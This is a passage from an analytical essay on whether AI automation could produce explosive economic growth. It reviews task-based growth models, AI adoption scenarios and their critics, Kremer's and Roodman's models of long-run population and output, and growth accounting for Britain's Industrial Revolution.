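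The table also assumes that every displaced worker moves to the remaining tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a much lower illustrative figure from Jones, in which GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, or half of the economy's inputs. The task model gives the same figure at an elasticity of 0.2 if displaced workers add nothing to the remaining tasks. If they all moved to those tasks, output would be 2.4 times as high as before. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on retraining and job search, which both take years.

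The elasticity between tasks, $\sigma$ in the table, is probably lower than the range of 0.45 to 0.87 that Erdil and Besiroglu rely on, which Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke found for the United States in 2020. That range measures how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy. When wages rise, firms buy less of what labour-intensive tasks produce and also hand some of those tasks to machines. An economy-wide estimate includes both responses, while $\sigma$ covers only the first.

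*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5, which comes from an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. It also reports other estimates above and below one, while Jones and Tonetti assume a value below 0.5. If the lower values are right, automating 90% of tasks would increase output by a factor in the tens, which is still enormous but less explosive.

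### Why the speed of adoption matters

A hundredfold gain spread evenly over 20 years means growth of 26% a year, but over 80 years it means only 6%. Even a ten-thousandfold gain over 80 years would average only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think 80 years is implausible and put the slowest likely transition at 30 to 40 years, because better chips, better software and spending on AI would together make up even a very large shortfall in computing power. But a hundredfold gain over 30 to 40 years averages 12% to 17% a year, well below their threshold for explosive growth.

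They argue that growth would be uneven. The last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, because by then they limit everything else. Suppose machines take over 1% of the original tasks each year, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and machines are plentiful wherever they can do the work. Automation then adds about 2 percentage points to growth at the start, 4 when half the tasks remain, and 20 when a tenth remain. It adds more than 30 only after 93 years, when about one task in fifteen is left. Under these assumptions, a slow transition ends in an explosion if machines take over the last few tasks as fast as the first. If the last tasks are much harder to automate, growth may rise more slowly or stop rising.

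What AI can do also differs from what firms use it for. Korinek and colleagues, of AI developer Anthropic's research institute, model the two separately in three scenarios for the United States up to 2030. In these scenarios, AI takes on a growing share of cognitive work, such as office, professional and sales jobs, while people keep doing the physical tasks.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
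|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks on which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The first three rows largely determine the result. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks and people use it on 60% of those, or 30% of all tasks. Multiplying this by the productivity gain (0.8 in logarithms) and by labour's 60% share of income gives a TFP gain of about 14%, close to the full model's 13.4%. If capabilities advanced just as fast but use reached only the modest scenario's 20%, the TFP gain would be about a third as large. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people currently use AI on about 10% of the tasks it can affect.

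More than half of the extreme scenario's GDP gain comes from additional capital. The capital stock ends up 56% above its path without AI because investors in the model respond strongly to higher returns. Korinek and colleagues assumed a stronger response than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, reasoning that a world market finances computing equipment and builders can install it within a year or two. Their assumption is a reasonable guess about data centres, but the 15% figure depends on it.

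Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. The middle scenario is close to the optimistic forecasts of 2023. Cunningham's compilation *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists extra growth of 1.5 percentage points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 points from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The McKinsey Global Institute expected 0.1 to 0.6 points.

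The model leaves out advances in robotics, and it can't produce hyperbolic growth because it omits some of the feedback between research and automation. A fully automated economy could therefore grow faster than the model's extreme scenario. But growth of 15% comes from a rapid change in how much work AI does, and the boost would fade once AI was doing all the cognitive work it could.

*AI and explosive growth redux*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports even faster growth from a similar amount of automation. In its model, growth may exceed 20% when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when AI has automated 50% to 70%. The researchers had expected explosive growth but were surprised by how early it appeared. Both models imply that double-digit growth does not require full automation. Both also either assume a fast rollout or derive it from assumptions about how computing power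 turns into automation, and no historical episode has tested those assumptions.

### Would today's measurements still hold?

Almost every number in these calculations comes from economies where labour is scarce and earns more than half of income. Economists estimate the elasticity of substitution from fairly small changes in wages and capital per worker, but the partial-automation table applies that estimate to a thousandfold increase in machine work. The formula holds the elasticity constant over that range only for convenience, and a small error in the elasticity changes the answer by orders of magnitude.

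Under full automation, the size and timing of the explosion depend instead on how easily capital can replace land, energy and minerals. The small share of income going to these inputs is weak evidence of how replaceable they are, because it shows only that they are not the main constraint at today's scale.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider how far land and sunlight would let output grow. By their figures, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much power from the sun as people use, and buildings and cities cover 1.5 million of about 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Without any improvement in efficiency, output could therefore grow about 67-fold before it ran out of land and a thousandfold before it ran out of sunlight. Growth of 30% a year would use up the land in 16 years and the sunlight in 27. If output doubled every year, as in Binder's estimate, the land would last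 six years.

These limits would leave time for only a short explosion. They are too loose in one respect, since nobody could capture all the sunlight and much habitable land has other uses. If people could turn only a tenth of the sunlight into usable energy, the energy limit would be about as tight as the land limit. Better technology would loosen both limits.

Some other input that nobody has identified yet might run short first. Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimate the chance of this from history. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since agriculture began, and one new bottleneck, slower population growth, appeared in that time. A standard rule for estimating the chance of rare events then gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth rises a further tenfold. They settle on a much lower figure because the returns to labour and capital look high today. Neither figure deserves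 much weight, because there is only one past bottleneck to estimate from.

### The case against double-digit growth soon

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept most of the theory. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) shows that a standard textbook model can produce a growth explosion with innocuous-looking parameter values, and they expect AI capabilities to keep advancing very quickly. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They are responding to people such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could push growth to 10% to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has written of 30% and beyond.

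They recommend thinking about how rich people will be before thinking about growth rates. An economy that grows 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. One that grows 16.6% a year becomes ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. They suspect most people would give lower forecasts if asked how rich people will be. This is a useful check on intuition, but it does not show that a tenfold rise is impossible, and intuitions from ordinary growth may be a poor guide under full automation.

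Their main argument is that double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold at once:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research.

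The fifth is the easiest to dispute. Erdil and Besiroglu's model reaches 30% growth with no technical progress if AI workers are cheap enough, and Binder's first estimate uses current production methods. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, faster research has raised the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, yet GDP grows 15% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that although a larger workforce with unchanged technology can produce more of the same goods, raising each person's living standard many times over may also take better goods. But they reply that output would be orders of magnitude higher if everyone lived as the richest people in their country do now.

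The first assumption is also stronger than these models require, since both the extreme scenario and Epoch AI's model reach double-digit growth with about 30% of tasks automated. The speed of adoption matters more than the share of tasks automated. AI would have to spread from a tenth of its possible uses to more than half within a few years, and many earlier technologies spread far more slowly.

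The second assumption is harder to dismiss. GDP growth is roughly the average growth in output across goods, weighted by spending. Suppose the output of automated goods grows 30% a year and the output of everything else grows 2%. If automated goods take 70% of spending, GDP grows about 22%. If they become so cheap that they take only 20%, GDP grows less than 8%. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and goods that people value for the human relationship.

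Erdil and Besiroglu respond that such objections often fail to take seriously an AI that can flexibly do what people do. This answers the worry about messy jobs, at least in the long run. It is less convincing for goods that buyers want a person to provide, because improving the machine doesn't remove that preference. Where demand for such goods is large, full automation in the strict sense never happens.

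The extreme scenario gives some reason for concern about the third assumption. Total labour income in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. Owners of capital, investing firms or people who receive transfers would therefore have to buy most of the extra output. Firms could fill the gap for a time, because an economy that is rapidly copying its factories uses much of its output to build them. But Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that layoffs reduce demand and so cause further layoffs, so they take the third assumption for granted in their 15% figure. None of these growth calculations allows for cyber damage either. A single large loss would lower output once, and only repeated or growing losses would keep growth down for a decade.

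*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* suggests why such arguments rarely change minds. Economists see bottlenecks as serious constraints on growth and study them with models built from parts that were already familiar ten years ago. People who expect AI to take over nearly every task see little in those models that is specific to AI.

Moll and Imas disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu about the long run less than it appears. Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, and Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds of explosive growth at some point this century, so both could be right.

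*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager on whether US output per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At these odds, anyone who puts the chance of such a year above 20% should expect to profit on average by taking MacAskill's side. His side would win in 2030 under the extreme scenario, but growth under the substantial scenario would fall far short of the threshold.

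## Did growth speed up as predicted while population rose with output?

For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Economists have tested whether this loop, the human counterpart of full automation, made growth accelerate.

### People in place of machines

The best-known model of the loop is the economist Michael Kremer's. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from a production function with two inputs:

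$$Y = A\,P^{1-\gamma}\,T^{\gamma}$$

Here $P$ is population, $T$ is land and $\gamma$ measures how strongly output depends on land. Land is fixed, so it can be set to 1. Income per person is then $AP^{-\gamma}$, which falls as more people share the same land.

The model's first assumption goes back to Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income per person is above a subsistence level $\bar y$ and shrinks when it is below, so income always returns to $\bar y$. The number of people the land can support is therefore

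$$P = \left(\frac{A}{\bar y}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

If $\gamma$ is one third, a 1% improvement in technology raises the population by about 3% and leaves income where it was.

Kremer also assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something, however many other people there are. Since everyone can use the same invention, technology grows at a rate proportional to population, $\dot A/A = \theta P$, where $\theta$ is research productivity per person. Population grows $1/\gamma$ times as fast as technology, which gives

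$$\frac{\dot P}{P} = \frac{\theta}{\gamma}\,P$$

In this equation, doubling the population doubles its growth rate. This is hyperbolic growth with $\varepsilon = 1$, so the population reaches infinity after a time equal to one divided by the current growth rate.

Separate evidence supports the Malthusian assumption. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compares pre-industrial societies and finds that better technology led to larger populations but not to significantly richer ones.

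The assumption about research is easier to dispute, because ideas may get harder to find. If technology follows the semi-endogenous equation $\dot A/A = cA^{-\phi}P^{\lambda}$, the population growth rate is proportional to $P^{\lambda-\gamma\phi}$, so it rises with population only if $\lambda/\phi > \gamma$. This is the same condition as for machines, $\lambda/\phi + \beta > 1$, because the returns to reproducible inputs, $\beta$, equal $1-\gamma$ here.

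### A million years of population

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. The estimates rise from 125,000 people at the start to 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1, 900 million in 1800 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Annual population growth was less than 0.001% before farming, 0.04% from 10,000 BC to the year 1, 0.07% from then until 1600, and 2% in the 1960s.

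Across 37 periods, population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and this linear relationship accounts for 92% of the variation in growth. The simple model implies that population growth is proportional to population raised to the power of 1. When Kremer estimated this power, he got values from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the method and sample.

A good fit does not show that population caused the acceleration, since technological progress might have sped up on its own. Kremer replies that if existing technology had sped up further progress enough to explain the acceleration, technology's growth rate would have risen about eightfold after the Second World War, which did not happen. His better evidence comes from regions that lost contact with each other.

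### Regions cut off after the ice age

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges linking the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by 1500, when contact had just resumed, because it started with the most people.

The regions' technology did rank in order of land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farming and calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, people died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that the four regions still inhabited had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order by coincidence.

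He also used the model to predict population density, starting every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre and choosing the strength of the feedback to match the Old World.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² in 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

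The model's figures for Australia and Tasmania look accurate mainly because it predicts hardly any growth there. Its figure for the Americas is too low by a factor of six, and it matches the Old World only if the feedback is about six times as strong as in the population regressions. Kremer points to uncertain starting populations and differences in land quality.

The order of the regions supports the model, but the size of the gaps does not. The order also rests on only a handful of cases. A large landmass has more plants and animals to domesticate, and that alone might have put the Old World ahead. Still, the comparison has one advantage over the world totals, which is that every observation predates the Industrial Revolution, so the result does not depend on it.

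### A forecast with a date

A dated prediction already existed when Kremer wrote. In 1960 three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a hyperbolic curve to them. The result in Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, was

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where $N$ is population and $t$ is the year. The curve reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They reported a margin of error of 5.5 years and calculated that Napoleon, using the evidence of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 30 years. They were arguing for birth control, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not believe population would really become infinite.

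Kremer's later regression implies nearly the same date. If population grew each year by 0.52 percentage points per billion people, the 1960 population of 3.02 billion would have become infinite in about 2023.

At the start of 2026, with less than a year left on the curve, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

| Start of year | Curve, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
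| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For more than 30 years, population was above the curve. Stuart Umpleby's website lists a 1987 follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994. It fell below the curve soon afterwards.

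The failure was visible in growth rates about ten years before it was visible in population totals. In the 1960s, population grew 2.0% a year, faster than the curve's 1.6%. The two rates were about equal in the 1970s, but in the 1980s population grew 1.8% a year while the curve required 2.4%. More people no longer brought faster growth. The reported margin of error did not account for this possibility, because it measured only how precisely the data determined the predicted date if the equation continued to hold.

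### Adding chance to the model

World output is a better test than population, since a rich society can put its output into research instead of children. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to it. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, describes the work in plain language, and *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* gives the mathematics. Informally, the model is

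$$\frac{\dot Y}{Y} = aY^{B} - \delta + \text{random shock}$$

where $a$ and $\delta$ are constants. Growth is exponential if $B$ is zero and hyperbolic if $B$ is positive. The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Each one changes the level of output and so affects all later growth, which earlier statistical work had ignored.

Roodman's output data run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. His preferred estimate of $B$ is 0.55, so the growth rate rises by almost half each time output doubles. Starting from 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in $10^{69}$. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* restates the forecast as a 50% chance that annual growth will reach 30% by 2043.

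The model predicts much less about the timing of a takeoff. In simulations that start in 10,000 BC, the median explosion comes in 1527, but one simulated history explodes before 3000 BC and others have not exploded by AD 5000. With a spread that wide, almost any date for the Industrial Revolution would have been compatible with the model.

Roodman also asked how likely each observation was, given only the data before it. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations based on data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the faster growth of the preceding decades. Observations since 1960 have been low relative to the model's predictions, and Roodman singles out the four since 1990. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, so these runs are evidence that the pattern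 of growth changed in the nineteenth century and changed again, in the opposite direction, in the twentieth.

The second break is large. Without the shocks, an economy with $B$ at 0.55 whose output is 28 years from becoming infinite must already be growing 6.5% a year, but world growth in 2019 was about 3%. In 2026 growth on the same path would be nearly 9%, and the International Monetary Fund projects 3.0%. For Roodman's forecast to hold, growth would have to triple quickly just to return to the curve. The doomsday forecast was in roughly the same position in the 1990s.

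He does not take the infinity literally. He argues that a system whose growth rises with its size is unstable and might collapse as well as explode. In one of his simulations, production uses up natural resources, and output shoots up, then falls to zero.

### How good are the early data?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little evidence that growth accelerated steadily before the Industrial Revolution. Much of the early data is guesswork. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

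Later population estimates are uncertain too, and whether growth sped up between the spread of farming and 1500 depends on which are right. The sources in Kremer's appendix give anything from 133 million to 300 million people for the year 1. Kremer prefers 170 million, which implies that population grew faster between the years 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before. It grew more slowly if we instead use the demographer John Durand's figures for both years, including 300 million for the year 1.

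Switching from population to output does not avoid the problem, because before 1500 the output series are largely the same set of population guesses. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reports that Angus Maddison's output series relies heavily on the same population atlas as Kremer's population series for all dates before 1500, and that De Long (1998) added income estimates to Kremer's series. Roodman's series assumes an income of $400 a head in 10,000 BC.

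Garfinkel's other main criticism is that the fit depends heavily on a few late observations. Of Kremer's 37 periods, 29 began before 1900, when there were fewer than 1.4 billion people, and the slope of the line depends mostly on the other eight. Garfinkel points out that a world with no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% afterwards would also show growth rising with population, although its growth accelerated only once. When he started in 10,000 BC and added one observation at a time, he could not reject plain exponential growth until about 1750. Giving long periods more weight made the acceleration significant much earlier, but only because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC.

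Kremer anticipated part of this criticism. He points out that random errors in the data work against his result, because an estimate that is too low makes a small population appear to grow fast afterwards. He also notes that the atlas's compilers thought population rose in steps after major inventions, so they had no reason to draw a smooth acceleration. This answers the charge that his theory was built into the data, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

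In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that it mostly tested whether growth was proportional to population, or $B = 1$, although any $B$ above zero leads to an explosion. Garfinkel accepted this. His own estimate of $B$ from data up to 1700 ranges from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both exponential growth and quite strong acceleration, so his evidence is better described as uninformative than as a case against the model. Roodman had also checked his forecast by shifting the early data up or down, and the median explosion date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But he shifted all the early figures in the same direction, so the check does not address errors that differ from one date to the next.

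The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed in the same discussion that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. But he argued that without them, one has to rely on which account seemed more plausible beforehand, and he thinks a single accelerating process with random shocks is simpler than several separate eras. Garfinkel gives more weight to historians, who say that foraging, farming and industrial economies worked differently. He argues that much of the growth in farming societies came from clearing land and spreading crops, and less from invention than Kremer's model implies. Garfinkel concluded that the two accounts are at least comparably plausible, and the data don't support a much stronger conclusion.

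### Growth in separate eras

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) models the rival account. It describes world output over two million years as three eras of steady exponential growth, which Hanson calls hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years in the first era, every 900 years in the second and every 15 years in the third. Kremer's population table gives similar doubling times for the first two eras, about 200,000 years before 10,000 BC and about 1,000 years between 5000 BC and 1500.

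In this account, growth was steady for most of history but rose sharply twice, when farming replaced hunting and when industry replaced farming. The shift to farming was abrupt, while the shift to industry was more gradual.

An era model has more parameters than Roodman's, so it should fit better, and a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Roodman also objects that Hanson's equation adds up growth processes that were all present from the start and took different lengths of time to become visible. The equation describes when growth changed but doesn't explain what in the economy changed it. An accelerating model at least includes a cause, because more output supports more people and more ideas.

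Modeling growth as a series of eras does not make an explosion unlikely. Hanson (1998) suggested in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that a new era might begin within about 50 years, with output doubling every one month to four years. Most of that range implies annual growth above the 30% threshold, which corresponds to a doubling time of 2.6 years. According to Roodman, Hanson's 2000 version puts the doubling time in days. The forecast changed so much between versions because it extrapolates from only two transitions.

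The choice between the accounts matters more for explaining what caused the acceleration. If growth rose smoothly with population, the feedback between output and ideas caused it, and replacing people with machines should restart that feedback. If growth jumped because of farming and then fossil fuels or new institutions, the historical record shows that large jumps can happen but offers little evidence for the feedback. Kremer's own tests find a break around 1800 if the data end in 1960, and Roodman's model matches the nineteenth century only with rare luck. Both results suggest that population growth alone does not explain the British takeoff, which some later models try to simulate directly.

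### How fast can people multiply?

In Kremer's simple model, population immediately reaches whatever number the land can feed. Actual populations take time to grow because children must be born and grow up, and settler colonies show how much this delay matters. Colonists had plenty of land, much of it taken from earlier inhabitants, so land did not limit growth for a time.

Malthus reported that the population of the North American colonies had doubled every 25 years. Growth was similar in the young United States, where Roodman puts it at 2.9% a year in the 1820s, including immigrants, which is a doubling every 24 years. Very few populations have ever grown faster from births. With land to spare, twice as many people with twice as many tools could produce about twice as much, which is close to an AK economy in which people are part of the capital. American output per person has grown 1.7%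 a year since 1820, and adding that to the population growth gives total growth of less than 5% a year.

Human biology keeps this figure low. For births alone to produce growth of 30% a year, population would have to rise about 1,500-fold in a generation of 28 years, so each woman would need some 3,000 surviving children. An economy whose reproducible workers were people could not have come near explosive growth, however strong the feedback from ideas. The absence of 30% growth before 1900 is therefore not evidence against a prediction about machines.

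### Why the feedback broke

The limit on births also explains how the loop ended. In Kremer's fuller model, population growth rises with income among the poor, because fewer children die, and falls with income among the rich, who choose to have fewer children. While technology improves slowly, population keeps up and income stays near subsistence. As technology improves faster, population can keep up only if income is somewhat higher, so living standards rise slowly. Eventually technology improves too fast for even the highest possible population growth to keep up. Income then rises past the level at which population growth peaks, and population growth starts to fall.

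More output stopped producing more people during the demographic transition, the change from high to low birth and death rates. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Women had 5.0 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.5 in the late 2010s.

One part of Kremer's explanation follows from biology, so it is not just an addition to save the model. Birth rates have a maximum, so population growth could not have accelerated forever. If technology kept speeding up, incomes had to start rising, even if nobody had ever chosen a smaller family.

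Population growth had already slowed when Kremer added the assumption of falling births to his model. He had reasons from outside his growth data. Studies of families showed that births rose with income over most of history but had recently begun to fall as income rose, and economists had explained this by the rising value of parents' time and of education. The mechanism is therefore real, but the slowdown before 1993 cannot count as a success for the model, because Kremer adjusted the model to include it. Population growth has since fallen further, to less than 1% a year, as he expected. This is a modest success, since demographers could expect the same without any theory of ideas.

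A second adjustment, that ideas get harder to find, is more difficult to defend. Falling births explain why population stopped accelerating, but the world still has more than three times as many people as in 1950. Under Kremer's simple research equation, technology should now be improving more than three times as fast as it was then. Instead, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate. The model needs the second adjustment to explain this steady growth, which is also the main evidence for the adjustment.

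This repair also affects the earlier period, because population growth accelerates only if $\lambda/\phi$ exceeds $\gamma$. Kremer put the ratio at 2 by comparing technical progress of 2% a year with population growth of 1%. Bloom and co-authors compared progress with research effort, which grew much faster than population, and got 0.32. If $\gamma$ was one third, which Kremer considers a generous figure, a ratio of 0.32 is slightly too low, and the model predicts no acceleration in the farming era. Garfinkel makes the general point that the model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth when its parameters are estimated from modern data.

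Roodman replies that the loop can still speed up growth if land matters less. He gives natural resources an exponent of 0.1 and lets capital and education grow with output. He recalculates the Bloom figures for his model and gets a ratio of about 0.25, still well above 0.1. One research equation can therefore cover both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the twentieth century only if land's exponent was well below a third, or if farmers found new ideas more easily than modern laboratories do.

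## Can capital accumulation explain the British Industrial Revolution?

If capital could drive growth by itself, a rise in the share of output invested would be enough to explain Britain's takeoff. Several economists accepted this explanation in the 1950s, when few figures existed to check it. Economic historians have since estimated British output, investment and capital for the whole period, though they still disagree about when growth began.

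### When did growth begin?

In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and co-authors published yearly estimates of output for England from 1270 and Great Britain from 1700. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (2016), Crafts and Mills extended the series to 1913 and fitted straight-line trends to it.

| Period | Trend growth of output per head, per year |
|---|---|
| 1270–1663 | 0.03% |
| 1664–1707 | 0.84% |
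| 1708–1822 | 0.27% |
| 1823–1913 | 1.03% |

The first row leaves out a sudden 36% rise in output per head after the Black Death of 1348, which killed almost half the population. Output per head stayed higher afterward, but lasting growth came much later, in two steps. From 1708 to 1822, output per head grew at a rate that would take about 260 years to double it, even though the first spinning machines and James Watt's steam engine date from these years. After 1822, it grew fast enough to double in 67 years.

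Growth in total output accelerated about forty years before growth in output per head. After 1781, trend growth rose from 0.60% to 2.04% a year for total output and from 0.67% to 2.66% for industrial output. Population was also growing quickly, so most of the early gain supported more people.

Estimates of growth during the early Industrial Revolution used to be much higher. Harley (2019), in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*, recalls that he and Nicholas Crafts independently revised them downwards in the late 1970s and early 1980s. According to Tepper and Borowiecki (2015) in *Accounting for breakout in Britain*, one mistake in the older work was treating textiles as representative of the whole economy. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* cites Crafts's revised figures, in which output per head grew 0.31% a year from 1700 to 1760 and only 0.35% from 1780 to 1801.

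Productivity may have started to grow much earlier. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate productivity from wages and population. They look for periods when wages were higher than population size would explain, because wages also rose whenever plague made workers scarce. They find no productivity growth before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

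The date of the takeoff therefore depends on what one measures.

| What changed | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Productivity began to grow | 1600 |
| Output per head began to grow | 1663 |
| Total output and industrial output sped up | 1782 |
| Output per head reached 1% growth a year | 1823 |
| Wages began to keep pace with output per worker | 1840 |

The last date comes from Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*.

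Each date is also uncertain. Crafts and Mills chose their break dates by eye, guided by the historical account of Broadberry and co-authors, and another team that looked for breaks in the same series put them in 1582 and 1853. When Crafts and Mills used a smooth trend instead of straight lines, the margins of error were so wide that no change in growth was statistically significant. Gregory Clark's rival estimates, which start from incomes instead of production, show that people were no richer at the time of the Industrial Revolution than 400 years earlier. Some series could thus support a model that generates a takeoff date anywhere between 1600 and 1840.

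### Did investment jump?

The economist W. Arthur Lewis wrote in 1954 that the central problem of development theory was to explain how a country that saves 4% or 5% of its income comes to save 12% to 15%. He argued that the extra saving comes from profits. Modern industry draws workers from overcrowded farms at a subsistence wage, so its owners keep most of what it earns and reinvest it. In 1956 Walt Rostow called this transition the "takeoff." In his account, an economy takes off when net investment rises from about 5% of national income to more than 10% within two or three decades, and some manufacturing industries grow fast. He dated the British takeoff to between 1783 and 1802.

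In an AK model, a rise in the investment rate directly raises growth. Allen's figures allow a rough test. In the late eighteenth century, profits were about 20% of British income and the yearly return on capital was about 10%, so capital was worth about two years of output. Both figures had doubled by the middle of the nineteenth century, so the ratio of capital to output was still about two. If output is always half the value of capital, raising net investment from 5% to 10% of output raises growth from 2.5% to 5% a year.

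Britain did not grow that fast or invest that much. The table's capital-stock growth rates are from Tepper and Borowiecki, who rely mostly on the historian Charles Feinstein's estimates. Net investment as a share of output is the growth rate of the capital stock times the capital-output ratio of two.

| Period | Growth of capital stock | Growth of capital per worker | Implied net investment, share of output |
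|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–60 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 1760–80 | 0.6% | −0.05% | 1.3% |
| 1780–1800 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1800–30 | 1.7% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| 1830–60 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 5.0% |

The figures in the last column are rough and exclude investment abroad, but they are so far below 10% that better data would be unlikely to support Rostow's claim. Gross investment, which includes replacing worn-out equipment, was higher. In his 1985 book on British growth, Crafts estimated it at about 6% of output in 1760, 8% in 1801 and 12% in 1831. The share doubled, but this took about seventy years, and most of the increase came after the two decades in which Rostow placed the takeoff.

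### Splitting growth into capital and productivity

A slow rise in investment could still account for slow growth. Growth accounting measures how much of it:

$$\text{growth of } \frac{Y}{L} \;=\; \alpha \times \text{growth of } \frac{K}{L} \;+\; \text{TFP growth}$$

The first term on the right is capital deepening. Economists use capital's share of income for $\alpha$, assuming that each input earns its marginal product in competitive markets.

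*Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) applies this to 1780–1860. Output per worker grew 0.78% a year, capital per worker grew about 0.55%, and capital's share was 40%. Capital deepening therefore contributed 0.22 percentage points, or 28% of the growth, and TFP contributed the other 0.56. Over the eighty years, capital deepening alone would have raised output per worker by 19% and TFP alone by 56%, and together they raised it by 86%.

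Even this may overstate capital's contribution, because better technology leads people to invest more. By the formula $g/(1-\alpha)$, TFP growth of 0.56% should eventually raise output per worker by 0.93% a year, once capital is growing as fast as output. Actual growth was lower because the workforce was growing 1.2% a year and investment could not quite keep capital growing as fast as output.

Errors in the output or capital figures distort estimates of TFP growth, so Pol Antràs and Hans-Joachim Voth estimated it from prices. If an economy gets more output from the same inputs, somebody must receive the extra income, so TFP growth should equal the average growth of real wages, rents and returns to capital, weighted by their shares of income. Crafts reports their results as 0.1% a year for 1770 to 1801, 0.5% for 1801 to 1831 and 0.6% for 1831 to 1860. These are close to the estimates from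 output and confirm that TFP growth was slow by modern standards.

An earlier set of accounts, from Crafts (1995), in *Exogenous or Endogenous Growth?*, splits total output instead of output per worker.

| Period | Output growth | From capital | From labour | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–80 | 0.6% | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1780–1831 | 1.7% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1831–73 | 2.4% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

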